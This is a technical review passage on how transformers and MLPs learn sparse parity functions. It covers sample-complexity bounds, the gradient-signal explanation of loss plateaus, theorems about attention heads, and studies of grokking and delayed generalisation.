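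More data doesn't always help when the training budget is limited. Paren finds that transformers can learn more slowly when the training set contains more distinct examples, and attributes the slowdown to optimisation, since extra examples cannot make the answer less certain.

### A capacity bound for transformers

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, carried the counting argument over to transformers. A transformer's weights vary continuously, so nobody can simply count the functions it computes. Instead, they bound the covering number, which is how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the class to within a margin ε on the training examples. For m examples of length n, they prove that

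log(covering number) ≤ (a factor for the model's width and the size of its weights) × log(mn) / ε²,

up to constants and smaller logarithmic terms. This logarithm plays the same role as log₂ 91,390 in the simple count. If the other factors stay fixed, the number of examples that guarantees good generalisation grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

The length has so little influence because attention weights always sum to 1. If the attention scores change slightly, the change in the output depends on the largest change at any one position, not on the total across positions.

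A bound like this is useful only if a transformer with small weights can compute sparse parity. Edelman and colleagues show that a one-layer solution, in which attention selects the relevant bits, meets this condition. The attention head's weights grow with the logarithm of n, and the feed-forward network's grow as a power of k. Functions that depend on which of the k bits are ones, not just how many, may need weights that grow like 2ᵏ.

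The theorem assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits and that the positional encodings are fixed in advance. If the model learns its encodings from a large enough class, the logarithm of the covering number could grow in proportion to n. The theorem also assumes that training has found weights within these limits that fit the data. It does not establish whether gradient descent can find them, which is the harder question for parity.

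Edelman and colleagues measured how many examples transformers need to learn the AND of three hidden bits, where the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 100 to 800 bits, using 50 to 200 examples, with 50 runs for each combination of string length and number of examples. A run succeeded if its validation accuracy passed 99% within 1,000 steps. The number of examples needed for more than half the runs to succeed grew more slowly than the string length, as the theory suggests, even though these models learned their positional encodings.

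In two runs on the AND of three bits out of 400, the model overfitted with 100 examples and generalised with 200. Counting gives a minimum of about 43 examples, because seven out of eight labels are 0 and each label therefore carries only about half a bit of information. The model thus needed only a few times the minimum, compared with about a hundred times for the four-bit parity. Each relevant bit of an AND correlates with the label on its own, so a learner can find the bits one at a time, which isn't possible with parity. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that parity needs more examples mostly because its relevant bits are harder to find.

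Edelman and colleagues did not measure how the number of examples required for parity grows. They trained transformers on parities of three relevant bits in strings of 10, 15 or 20 bits, drawing a new batch of 2,048 strings at each of 10,000 steps. Accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. Only 1,024 ten-bit strings exist, so a single batch contains most of them, and the number of examples the model needed at that length cannot be determined from this result. They could not get transformers to learn any parity on strings longer than 50 bits. The capacity bound does not predict this failure, because it depends on the logarithm of the length, which changes little between 20 and 50 bits.

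### A bound based on flat solutions

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* uses the sharpness of the solution, as well as the size of its weights, to work out how many examples are needed. If a solution is not sharp, the model still works after small random changes to all its weights, so the training data only has to determine them roughly, which takes fewer examples. The paper constructs by hand a transformer that computes sparse parities and sums of them, and bounds its sharpness and the size of its weights. It then assumes that training finds a solution that has zero training error, is no sharper than the construction, and has weights that are no larger.

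This assumption is stronger than the claim that training favours small, flat solutions, because training could still arrive at a sharper solution that has smaller weights. Experiments support the assumption for 20-bit strings and functions that combine up to five bits at a time. With 8,192 training examples, the learned models had roughly a hundredth of the construction's sharpness and weight size. The gap between training and test error also grew faster than linearly with the number of bits combined, as the bound predicts.

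If we leave out the term for how sharpness changes as the weights move, and a negligible term for the confidence level, the bound on the expected loss is approximately

σ²G + Σ√(L/m) / σ.

Here m is the number of training examples, and σ is the size of the random changes, which one can choose to minimise the bound. G and L come from the sharpness and weight size of the construction. For a single parity of k bits, G grows as k³, while L grows as k³ plus a term containing (log n)². Σ, which is 0.01 in the paper, measures how much the trained model's loss varies between strings.

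For four bits among 40, the paper's formulas give G ≈ 10,268 and L ≈ 1,594. With 2,500 examples, the bound on the squared error is about 1.6. The labels are 0 and 1, so a model that always outputs ½ has a squared error of 0.25. The bound stays above 0.25 until there are about 700,000 examples. It is therefore consistent with the failures at 1,000 examples and the successes at 2,500, but can't be used to predict either result.

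Even 700,000 is optimistic. Σ ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 in the paper's trained models, and at 0.1 the figure becomes 70 million. Those models had already learned their target. In a model that had memorised its examples and was wrong on half of all new strings, Σ would be about 0.5, so using a small value partly assumes that the model has learned the target, which is what the bound is supposed to explain.

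Including the omitted sharpness term would loosen the bound further. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the paper reports a non-vacuous bound (one that rules something out) at 8,192 examples when it estimates this term by experiment. With a purely mathematical estimate, it takes about two billion examples. For the same function with a million examples, the bound is 0.33 using the experimental estimate, compared with 1.01 for a bound in the style of Edelman and colleagues. The Edelman-style formula gives about 31 for the four-bit parity with 2,500 examples, which is also far too large to be informative.

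Bounds of this type often have loose constants, so a fairer test is whether they grow in the right way. The table compares the two tasks that Bhattamishra and colleagues tried.

| Quantity | 4 of 40 bits | 5 of 100 bits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of labels | 17 | 27 | 1.6 times |
| Equations for Gaussian elimination | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| Examples before the flatness bound beats guessing | 700,000 | 2.5 million | 3.5 times |
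| Conjectured sample requirement, n^(k/2) | 1,600 | 100,000 | 63 times |
| Examples for the first gradient, nᵏ⁻¹ | 64,000 | 100 million | 1,600 times |
| Statistical query bound, nᵏ | 2.56 million | 10 billion | 3,900 times |
| Observed in transformers | 1,000 to 2,500 | No success | Unknown |

If the sample requirement rose by a factor of 3.5, as the flatness bound does, fewer than 10,000 examples should have been enough for the larger task. The failure fits better with the last three formulas, which describe how hard it is to find the relevant bits by gradient descent. Of these, only n^(k/2) is also close to the threshold at 40 bits. But one threshold and one failure cannot confirm a formula, and the larger models may have failed because they had too few training steps rather than too few examples.

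## The plateau and sudden rise when every example is new

When every training example is new, a network never runs out of data, so any remaining difficulty lies in finding the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network this way on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two, three or four relevant bits. In most of them, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then climbed quickly to 100%.

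### How long the plateau lasts

The networks included MLPs of several widths, single neurons with zigzag or wave-shaped activation functions, and a transformer. All except the transformer and the narrowest MLPs learned every task at every batch size from 1 to 1,024. Success required only that at least 5 of 25 runs reach 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates.

Training took at most c·n^(αk) steps, where n is the string length, k is the number of relevant bits, and c and α are small constants that depend on the network. Training time therefore grows roughly as a power of n, and the exponent rises with k, much as in the statistical query bound. On longer strings, with a constant learning rate, it grows faster than this.

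The transformer was harder to train. It needed batches of at least 16 strings and the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It learned only a few of the smallest tasks with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights. With Adam and batches of 32, it learned the parity of three bits out of 50.

### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues tested in several ways whether training produces such a curve by searching at random until it finds the right set of bits.

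In a million training runs, Barak and colleagues found that some took far longer than the median, but none finished in much less time. A random search would sometimes succeed early. There are 4,060 sets of three bits among 30, so if a million learners each guessed one set at random, about 250 would be right the first time.

They also started several runs from the same initial weights but with different random batches. These runs took similar amounts of time, while runs from different initial weights varied widely. If the noise in the batches were driving a random search, the choice of batches should have mattered more.

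Barak and colleagues trained MLPs with up to three million neurons on parities of three bits out of 30, 40 or 50. Beyond a certain width, extra neurons hardly shortened the typical training time, although they made very slow runs less common. If the networks were searching at random, a thousand times as many neurons could try a thousand times as many guesses at once, and training would finish about a thousand times sooner.

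MLPs with 100 neurons learned a parity of three bits among 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong, though training took much longer. So the networks don't seem to be using something like Gaussian elimination either, because wrong labels would ruin it.

### What the first gradient contains

Barak and colleagues explain the learning by a small signal in the gradient. The simplest case is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones.

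Suppose all the weights start at 1, the bits are +1 or −1, and the loss is minus the product of the label and the output. The average gradient for weight i is then

gᵢ = −average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ · [1 if x₁ + … + xₙ > 0, otherwise 0].

If bit i is relevant, multiplying χ_S(x) by xᵢ leaves a parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits, because xᵢ² = 1. If bit i is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits.

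The bracket is 1 when most of the bits are +1, so for odd n it equals ½ + ½·majority(x). The constant ½ contributes nothing, because every parity averages to zero. The gradient is therefore minus half the correlation between majority and a parity of either k − 1 or k + 1 bits. This correlation is a Fourier coefficient of majority, with degree equal to the number of bits in the parity.

Majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. Majority's squared Fourier coefficients add up to 1, and this total is spread over many more large sets than small ones. Among 41 bits there are 10,660 sets of three but 749,398 sets of five. For odd n and even k, the smaller parity's coefficient is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1) times the larger parity's in absolute value. Barak and colleagues call this difference in size the Fourier gap.

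The formula gives these gradients for strings of 41 bits:

| Relevant bits | Size of gradient at a relevant bit | Size of gradient at any other bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0016 | 39 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00013 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.00013 | 0.00002 | 7 |

The gradient is always larger at the relevant bits, but it shrinks quickly as their number grows.

For odd k this neuron gets no signal. Flipping every bit reverses the majority but leaves a parity of an even number of bits unchanged, so the two are uncorrelated. Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks could not learn odd-sized parities without a bias, a constant added to the sum that breaks this symmetry.

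### How the signal builds up while accuracy stays flat

Each training step uses a noisy estimate of the gradient. Barak and colleagues compare the path of each weight to a random walk with a drift. The random part grows like the square root of the number of steps, whereas the drift grows linearly, so the drift eventually exceeds the random part. This happens sooner for weights on the relevant bits because their drift is larger.

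If the average gradient stays at its initial value, we can estimate how long this takes for four relevant bits among 41. Each example moves a weight by −1, 0 or +1 times the learning rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the drift at a relevant bit is 0.0016 per example. The accumulated drift equals the typical random displacement after about 190,000 examples, or 6,000 batches of 32. The relevant weights stand out reliably from the 37 others only after roughly ten times as many examples. The order-of-magnitude estimate of 64,000 examples for the first gradient omitted constant factors like these.

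This progress does not show in the loss or accuracy, because a network must use all the relevant bits before it can beat chance. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights of a single sinusoidal neuron and found that the loss began to fall only once the weights on the relevant bits had outgrown all the others.

They also suggest measuring progress by the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value, which does not require knowing which bits are relevant. During the plateau, this distance grows faster than it would from noise alone. The Fourier gap is another such measure. For the sinusoidal neuron, it increased during training, so the signal became easier to detect as the weights moved. The theory does not explain this increase.

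A simplified network shows why the final rise is so fast. It divides the string into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums. On average, the gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, its size is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If they all start at 1 and have a common value v, then v grows at the rate

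dv/dt = vᵏ⁻¹.

With four relevant bits, the weights grow eight times as fast once they have doubled as they did at the start, and a thousand times as fast once they are ten times their starting size.

Accuracy lags behind because the network must get the sign of every block right, or make an even number of mistakes. With four blocks, if the sign of each block's sum has a correlation of 0.3 with the relevant bit, the correlation between the output and the label is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, and accuracy is 50.4%. If each block's correlation is 0.9, accuracy is about 83%. Barak and colleagues prove that for three or more relevant bits, the share of training time that this network spends with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. By a rough calculation from their equations, the share is 96% for four blocks of 100 bits.

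Some networks learn parity without a plateau. With large batches, the error fell steadily from the start in wide MLPs that raise each neuron's sum to the power k instead of using ReLU. Barak and colleagues do not know why this happens with some activation functions and not others.

### The role of the starting weights

The exact formula applies to neurons whose weights all start at +1 or −1. Most networks instead draw their starting weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, and it is hard to prove that the Fourier gap is large enough for these. Barak and colleagues therefore computed the gap exactly for random neurons with 15 inputs. A sizeable fraction had gaps about as large as the majority function's.

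This cannot hold for parities of every size. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, with the standard Gaussian initialisation, gradient descent on a ReLU network needs a number of steps exponential in the number of relevant bits. The proof uses the same Fourier coefficients of threshold functions, this time to show that the signal is too small. The result is compatible with the experiments because the number of steps need not be large when only three or four bits are relevant.

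Whether a feed-forward network learns full parity can depend on its starting weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent learns full parity efficiently if the weights start as random signs, but fails if enough Gaussian noise is added to those signs. One possible reason why signs help is that, for odd n, the majority function correlates as strongly with the parity of all n bits as with a single bit. The theorem does not cover attention, so it does not show whether better starting weights would also help the transformers that failed on full parity.

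Starting weights can also make the signal larger. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* proves that, when k of n bits are relevant, a sparsely connected MLP with width of order (n/k)ˢ can take one useful gradient step with a batch of order (n/k)^(k−s−1). For four relevant bits among 40, n/k is 10, so each tenfold increase in width cuts the batch size about tenfold. This guarantees that part of the network correlates with the parity after that step, but not that further training makes the whole network accurate.

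### Hidden progress in attention

In an MLP, each neuron has a separate weight for every input bit, so the relevant weights can grow individually. A transformer applies the same attention weights at every position, so it has to identify the relevant bits by their positional encodings. Barak and colleagues observed the plateau in transformers, but their proofs cover only MLPs and the simplified product network.

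Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that attention improved during the plateau on a task similar to parity. Their model receives 16 numbers and has to add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The task resembles parity because one number of a pair reveals almost nothing about the sum. They trained a one-layer, single-head transformer on fresh batches of 256 examples and measured the share of its attention that went to the correct positions. This share was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

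They then multiplied the attention at the correct positions by ten during training, which shortened the plateau. Reducing it there lengthened the plateau. They also gave the model the embeddings and attention weights from a finished run and trained only the later layers, and the plateau disappeared. Giving it only the feed-forward layer from a finished run made little difference. Learning where to attend was therefore the slow part. The task is easier than sparse parity in that the relevant numbers are always next to each other.

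Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, obtained similar results with parities. Their one-layer transformer receives 16 bits and predicts 16 output bits, each the parity of a different hidden set of three. The total loss drops suddenly each time the model learns one of the parities. In the case they examined closely, two attention heads shifted at that moment from nearly uniform attention to the relevant bits. The order and timing in which the model learned the parities varied with the random seed. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant bits, the model learned the task almost at once.

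At 32 input bits, their models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. When each output depends on all 32 bits, every output bit is the same. The model predicts each output with the earlier ones as input, so it can get 31 of the 32 right by copying and needs to compute a parity only once. The success in that case therefore doesn't show that full parity is easy to learn.

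More attention heads consistently lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This resembles the parallel random search that Barak and colleagues ruled out for MLPs. But extra heads could also help without random search, if every head builds up a weak signal and some start closer to the relevant positions than others.

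Heads may also influence one another. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes heads that first compete for the same pattern and then specialise one after another. That task gives the heads an obvious starting point because some positions matter more than others, whereas the relevant bits of a parity all matter equally.

### Theorems about training attention heads

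In *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) set out to prove that gradient descent can direct attention heads to the relevant bits. Their transformer has one layer and k heads. It represents positions as evenly spaced points on a circle, and each head starts pointing in a random direction. The feed-forward layer is frozen and already converts the share of ones among the relevant bits into their parity, so training only has to locate those bits.

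According to the theorem, the loss shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor at every step. The model has 18k + 2 parameters whatever the length of the string, or 74 for four relevant bits. A feed-forward network needs at least one weight for each of the n bits, because it cannot learn a parity that includes a bit it has no connection to. The best guarantee that Han and Ghoshdastidar cite for such networks uses on the order of nk⁷ log k parameters.

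Training may still be slow despite the saving in parameters. The theorem assumes that every gradient is an average over all 2ⁿ strings, and the guaranteed improvement per step contains a factor of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For 40 bits, this factor is about one in two trillion, so training could take trillions of steps to choose among only 91,390 candidate sets and still satisfy the guarantee.

A companion theorem shows that, for some choice of relevant bits, a transformer with frozen attention and a trained feed-forward layer does little better than guessing unless the number of heads or the size of its weights grows with the string length. With only a few heads, at least one position receives very little attention in most strings, so flipping the bit there hardly changes the output.

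Han and Ghoshdastidar have since replaced this version with *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, whose main theorem covers only two relevant bits. The new model has two heads and outputs minus the product of their weighted averages. Each position has a fixed random vector, and training changes only each head's query vector, which determines where that head attends. The two query vectors start in opposite directions so that the heads do not end up attending to the same bit.

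With these assumptions, a single gradient step is enough. The gradient pulls both heads towards the relevant positions with a strength of order 1/n². Its pull towards any other position is only about √(log n / m) times as strong, where m is the length of the position vectors. A very large learning rate, at least m^(3/2)·n², turns this difference into nearly complete attention on one relevant bit per head. The difference in pull plays the same role as the Fourier gap in an MLP.

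The product output also shows why larger parities are harder. When attention is uniform, the average product of the label and the output has magnitude 2/n² for two relevant bits, or about 0.001 for 40-bit strings. If we extend the model to k heads in the same way, the magnitude becomes k!/nᵏ, or about 0.00001 for four relevant bits in strings of the same length.

The theorem requires m to be at least (log n)⁴, which grows much more slowly than n. But with natural logarithms and no constant factor, this minimum is about 185 for 40-bit strings and stays above n until strings reach about 5,500 bits. The parameter count also leaves out the n position vectors because they are frozen. Much shorter vectors worked in experiments, where 60 entries were enough for strings of 40 bits and considerably longer ones.

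Han and Ghoshdastidar also prove a version for a finite training set, but it requires at least m·n⁴ examples. Known guarantees for feed-forward networks require far fewer, with the number growing like n² or more slowly. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments on strings of 40 to 600 bits, the number of examples the transformer needed grew roughly in proportion to the length, so the bound is probably loose.

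### What remains unproved for ordinary transformers

An ordinary transformer has to learn how to combine the relevant bits while it is still finding them. Both versions of the theorem remove this difficulty by fixing the output layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments with three relevant bits suggest that this matters a great deal. The model quickly learned the task at both 40 and 100 bits when its output was a fixed product. With a trainable feed-forward layer and six heads, it succeeded in only some runs at 40 bits, and at 100 bits it converged only with the longest position vectors they tried.

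The proof for two bits does not extend easily to larger parities either, because two opposite starting directions cannot separate three or more heads. None of these theorems covers ordinary training, which combines small batches, learned positional encodings, the Adam optimiser and thousands of steps in which all the layers change together.

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) notes that one-layer transformers trained end to end tend to fail on parity without step-by-step guidance. Transformers have nonetheless learned small sparse parities. The best-supported explanation for these successes is that attention gradually moves towards the relevant bits during the plateau. The evidence for this comes from measurements and interventions, and the proofs cover only simpler models.

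### Why this plateau is not grokking

Grokking requires a fixed training set that the model can memorise first, and there is no such set when every batch is freshly sampled. Except on very short strings, the model has almost certainly never seen the examples in a new batch, so training and validation accuracy both stay low and then rise together. Baherwani and colleagues also distinguish this kind of abrupt learning from grokking.

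The two delays also differ in what the model can learn from. During the fresh-sample plateau, the loss stays high and every batch adds a little evidence about which bits are relevant, whereas in grokking the model has already memorised the training labels, so they provide little signal. Barak and colleagues also observed grokking when they trained MLPs repeatedly on small sets of examples.

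## Delayed generalisation on a fixed training set

### Two definitions of grokking

Strictly, grokking means that a model fits its training examples almost perfectly while its accuracy on new strings stays at chance, and that validation accuracy rises only after a long delay. People also use the word more loosely for any run in which validation accuracy lags behind training accuracy and catches up later, even if the model began to generalise before it had fitted the whole training set.

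Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term "grokking" in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks fitted the training data quickly and generalised much later, which is grokking in the strict sense.

*Two Speeds of Learning* defines this pattern using accuracy thresholds. Memorisation is complete once training accuracy reaches 99% and stays there for at least three saved checkpoints. On sparse parity, generalisation begins when smoothed test accuracy stays above 60% for three checkpoints, and it ends when test accuracy reaches 95% of its eventual maximum. Strict grokking requires a clear gap between the end of memorisation and the start of generalisation.

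A model that has fitted only some of the training labels can still learn from its remaining errors. Once it has fitted all of them, something other than training error has to change the weights, and an explanation of delayed generalisation has to identify what that is.

The transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on a parity of four bits among 40 meet only the loose definition. Their training accuracy climbed gradually while validation accuracy stayed near 50%, and then the two met. The models never spent a long period fitting the whole training set while still failing on new strings. A model that had memorised 60% of its labels and guessed the rest, for example, would score about 80% on the training set and 50% on validation. The other 40% of the training set would still produce large errors, which carry the same kind of weak signal about the relevant bits as fresh samples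 do. The observed curves could therefore come from the same slow, hidden learning that happens during the plateau on fresh samples, with some memorisation on top. That makes them weak evidence for any theory of what happens after memorisation.

### Small training sets in feed-forward networks

Barak and colleagues found strict grokking on sparse parity in MLPs. They trained on fixed sets of far fewer than nᵏ examples and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When they varied only the number of examples, they found that at intermediate sizes, training error reached zero long before test error did.

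It makes sense that the gap appears at intermediate training set sizes. If the set is very small, chance correlations hide the relevant bits, and the network may memorise the labels without ever learning the rule. A large set takes longer to memorise and makes the true signal clearer, so the network may find the rule before it has fitted every example.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied the neurons of a feed-forward network with one hidden layer as it grokked a sparse parity. They describe two subnetworks that compete to determine the output. A dense subnetwork, spread over many neurons, fits the training labels first. A sparse subnetwork of only a few neurons computes the parity, and test accuracy rises when this subnetwork comes to dominate the output.

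Parity fits this description well. A parity of k bits needs only k ReLU neurons, so three neurons are enough for three relevant bits, whereas memorising a thousand unrelated labels takes many more. But the observation is only that two changes happen at the same time. *Two Speeds of Learning* argues that this does not explain why generalisation is delayed.

The sparse subnetwork also has no clear counterpart in a transformer, which finds the relevant bits through attention and has no separate weights for each bit.

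### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* includes transformers in the comparison. It reports experiments on modular addition, the composition of permutations, and a parity of three bits among 40. For the parity, a one-layer transformer with vectors of width 1,024 trained on 1,000 strings for 3,000 passes, or about 6,000 steps. An MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons trained on 1,200 strings.

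Bhattamishra and colleagues found that 1,000 examples of the same string length were too few for any of their transformers to learn a four-bit parity. The three-bit task is easier. It has only 9,880 possible sets of relevant bits and a conjectured sample requirement, n^(k/2), of about 250.

The analysis divides each network into two parts,

f(x) = W φ(x).

The encoder φ covers everything up to the last hidden vector, which represents the string. The readout W is the final linear layer, which converts that vector into a score for each label. The paper's thesis is that both parts learn throughout training, but the readout quickly adapts to the training strings while the encoder slowly develops features that also work on new strings.

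The transformer's representations have 1,024 entries and there are only 1,000 training strings, which makes it plausible that the model could fit the training set quickly. If the 1,000 representation vectors are linearly independent, some linear readout fits any labels, even when the features have nothing to do with parity.

#### How the measures work

The main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. The researchers take 30 strings with each label and project their representations onto a random subspace. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the labels at least half the time. If the representations were unrelated to the labels, it would be about 30 for these 60 strings, by a theorem of Thomas Cover. It falls as the encoder gets better at sorting the strings by label.

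A higher critical dimension under random projection indicates that a readout would have to be chosen more precisely, which the accuracy of the best possible boundary does not show. For example, if two clouds of points are stretched parallel to the boundary between them while their centres stay fixed, the best boundary remains just as accurate, but far fewer random projections keep the clouds apart, so the critical dimension rises.

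A second measure is the linear probe. The researchers freeze the encoder, train a new readout with strong weight decay, and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the new readout does much better on unseen strings, the encoder contains information that the model is not yet using.

The third measure compares the similarity of representations with the similarity of labels. With labels y of +1 or −1, m strings, and Kᵢⱼ as the inner product of the representations of strings i and j, it is approximately

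alignment = Σ yᵢ yⱼ Kᵢⱼ / (m √(Σ Kᵢⱼ²)),

where both sums run over all pairs. It is high when strings with the same label have similar representations and strings with different labels do not. Under idealised conditions, the numerator divided by m² is also the rate at which the squared-error loss would start to fall if one trained a new readout from zero. The researchers calculate the alignment separately for training and test strings. A higher value on the training strings means that further updates to the readout would mostly help with those.

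#### What they found on sparse parity

In the MLPs and transformers that grokked, the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Across all tasks and architectures, 20% to 80% of the total fall on training strings came before generalisation began, compared with 5% to 50% on test strings. The gap in alignment between training and test strings was typically largest after the model had fitted its training set but before it began to generalise, and it shrank as test accuracy rose.

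If the encoder was already separating unseen strings by label before test accuracy rose from near 50%, some of its features must have combined all three relevant bits, at least weakly, because no other features correlate with the parity label.

The evidence for transformers on this task is limited, though, because only one of three runs with different random seeds clearly grokked. The reported averages include all three runs. The paper's general conclusions about grokking therefore depend much more on the results for MLPs and for the other two tasks.

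The comparison with runs that did not grok has a similar weakness. For the transformer, the researchers removed the delay by using 5,000 training strings, but they also halved the learning rate and divided weight decay by ten. The smaller alignment gap in those runs could come from any of these changes, although the larger training set is the obvious candidate.

Another problem is that the memorisation may not all be in the readout. The alignment formula contains only the representations and the labels, not W. If alignment is higher on training strings than on test strings, the encoder itself has sorted the training strings by label in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. Some of the memorisation must then be in the encoder, so the division between a slow encoder that generalises and a fast readout that memorises is less clean than the paper's thesis suggests.

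Conclusions about MLPs may not carry over to transformers. As the MLPs learned, the average representations of different labels came to point in more similar directions, while the directions in which strings of each label varied became less similar. In transformers, both trends went the other way. The paper is inconsistent about whether labels are easier to separate when the directions of variation are more similar or less similar. The result is better evidence that the architectures learn differently than of how either one learns.

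#### The view that features are frozen until late

These measurements challenge the influential explanation that Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In their account, a network starts in a "lazy" regime, in which training reweights its initial features but barely changes them. This is enough to memorise the training set. The network generalises later, when it enters a "rich" regime in which the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues developed the theory for a two-layer network learning a polynomial.

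The critical dimension fell well before test accuracy rose, which counts against a sharp switch. If the features had not changed until the switch, the critical dimension should have stayed flat until test accuracy rose. A gradual version of the explanation is easier to reconcile with this result. In cases where only 5% of the improvement on test strings came before generalisation began, most of the useful feature learning happened late.

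On sparse parity, both sides have reason to expect the features to change at some point. Barak and colleagues give a theorem about learners that have D fixed features of bounded size and a readout of size at most R. If

D·R² < ε² · C(n, k),

then for at least one set of relevant bits the hinge loss, a standard measure of classification error, stays above 1 − ε. A model that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. With 100 fixed features, R = 1 and three relevant bits among 40, the loss therefore stays above about 0.9 for some parity. A small network cannot solve the task in the lazy regime, whatever its readout does.

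The theorem is inconclusive for larger networks. In the lazy regime, a network has as many features as adjustable weights, and the MLP in *Two Speeds of Learning* has about 41,000 weights, more than the 9,880 possible parities.

### Running parity with 64 and 1,280 examples

Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States in Parity Learning*, trained eight-layer transformers with about 26,500 adjustable weights on running parity. Given 11 bits, the model outputs the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on up to all 11. The last output is full parity, but training also supplies the correct answer for every shorter prefix.

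Ma could test each model on every string of 11 bits, since there are only 2,048. Accuracy here means the share of strings for which every output is correct. Guessing would get every output right for about one string in 2,000.

#### Memorisation with 64 examples

All 24 models trained on 64 strings fitted them perfectly. At that point their median accuracy on the other 1,984 strings was 5%, and it stayed poor through 4,000 training steps.

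The 64 strings are enough to determine the rule. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) ran Gaussian elimination on the same kind of training set and recovered a rule that was correct on all 2,048 strings. The transformers trained on that set got 50.04% of the answers right for the four longest prefixes, but they gave their answers with near certainty.

The same models got 70.7% of individual answers right on new strings, averaged over all prefix lengths. This does not by itself show partial generalisation, because short prefixes repeat across strings and a model can memorise their answers. Among 64 random strings, all eight combinations of the first three bits almost certainly occur, and about 87% of the 32 combinations of the first five do. Validation accuracy therefore has to be compared with chance on the long prefixes.

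#### Generalisation with 1,280 examples

The larger training set has 1,280 randomly drawn strings, 963 of them distinct. In the 24 runs that Ma analyses, accuracy on new strings first passed 80% between epochs 51 and 168, with a median of 94. An epoch is one pass through the training set, or ten steps here, so this took about 500 to 1,700 steps.

These runs did not grok in the strict sense. Ma reports that accuracy on training strings and new strings rose at about the same time, and contrasts this with grokking. With 64 examples, the models memorised but did not generalise in the time allowed, and with 1,280 they generalised without memorising first.

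Generalisation may be delayed for training sets of between 64 and 256 strings. After about 4,000 steps, accuracy on the long prefixes was at chance for sets of up to 64 strings but nearly perfect for 256. When Ma allowed only 120 epochs, half the runs passed 80% only with about 1,100 examples. The smaller sets thus needed more passes over the data, as one would expect if the models generalised late. But Ma reports only the final accuracies for the smaller sets, so it is unknown whether training accuracy rose before test accuracy.

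Filling in gaps from similar strings is unlikely to fully explain how the models generalised, even though the 963 strings make up 47% of all possible inputs. In Ma's results on longer strings, half the runs succeeded with a much smaller share. For 15 bits, this took about 2,600 examples, or 8% of the number of possible strings. For 19 bits, it took about 9,300, or less than 2%.

#### Losing the rule and finding it again

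Many models reached high accuracy and then lost it. Ma selected the 24 of 30 runs whose accuracy fell below 50% by epoch 220. Of these, 20 returned to at least 80% by that epoch.

The selection does not exaggerate the problem much. In a separate group of 160 runs with 1,280 examples, Ma found that 131 passed 80% within 150 epochs and 108 of these later fell below 50%. In another 16 runs, which lasted 600 epochs, every model lost the rule and regained it at least once. Someone who measures a model only at the end of training could therefore count it as a failure when it had learned the rule earlier and was about to recover it.

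The models first stopped giving correct answers for the long prefixes, and usually still gave correct answers for the short ones. When they recovered, they began answering correctly again in order of prefix length.

Large training steps seem to be part of the cause. Ma compared 84 pairs of runs that were identical until they first reached 80% accuracy. After that, one run in each pair kept its learning rate, while the other's gradually fell to 2% of its original value. Accuracy later dropped below 50% in 56 of the constant-rate runs and 29 of the falling-rate runs. At the end of training, 59 of the constant-rate models were accurate, compared with 79 of the others.

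This fits the idea that a model of a highly sensitive function sits in a narrow valley of the loss landscape, and a large step can throw it out. Ma measured the curvature of the loss before and after the drop in 12 runs, but the changes varied too much to be distinguished from zero, so the explanation remains a guess.

#### Adding new strings to a memorised set

Ma also continued training 25 models that had memorised 64 strings. One copy of each model received 1,216 new strings, and another received 1,216 repeats drawn from the original 64.

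To follow what the models were learning, Ma arranged each model's answers for a given prefix in a table, with one row for each setting of the first five bits and one column for each setting of the last six. In the table of a true parity, changing the first five bits flips either every answer in the row or none. Any two rows are therefore identical or opposite, and the table contains a single pattern, apart from sign. Ma calculated the effective number of patterns, which would be about 22 if the answers were coin tosses. In the memorising models it averaged 9.4 for the long prefixes.

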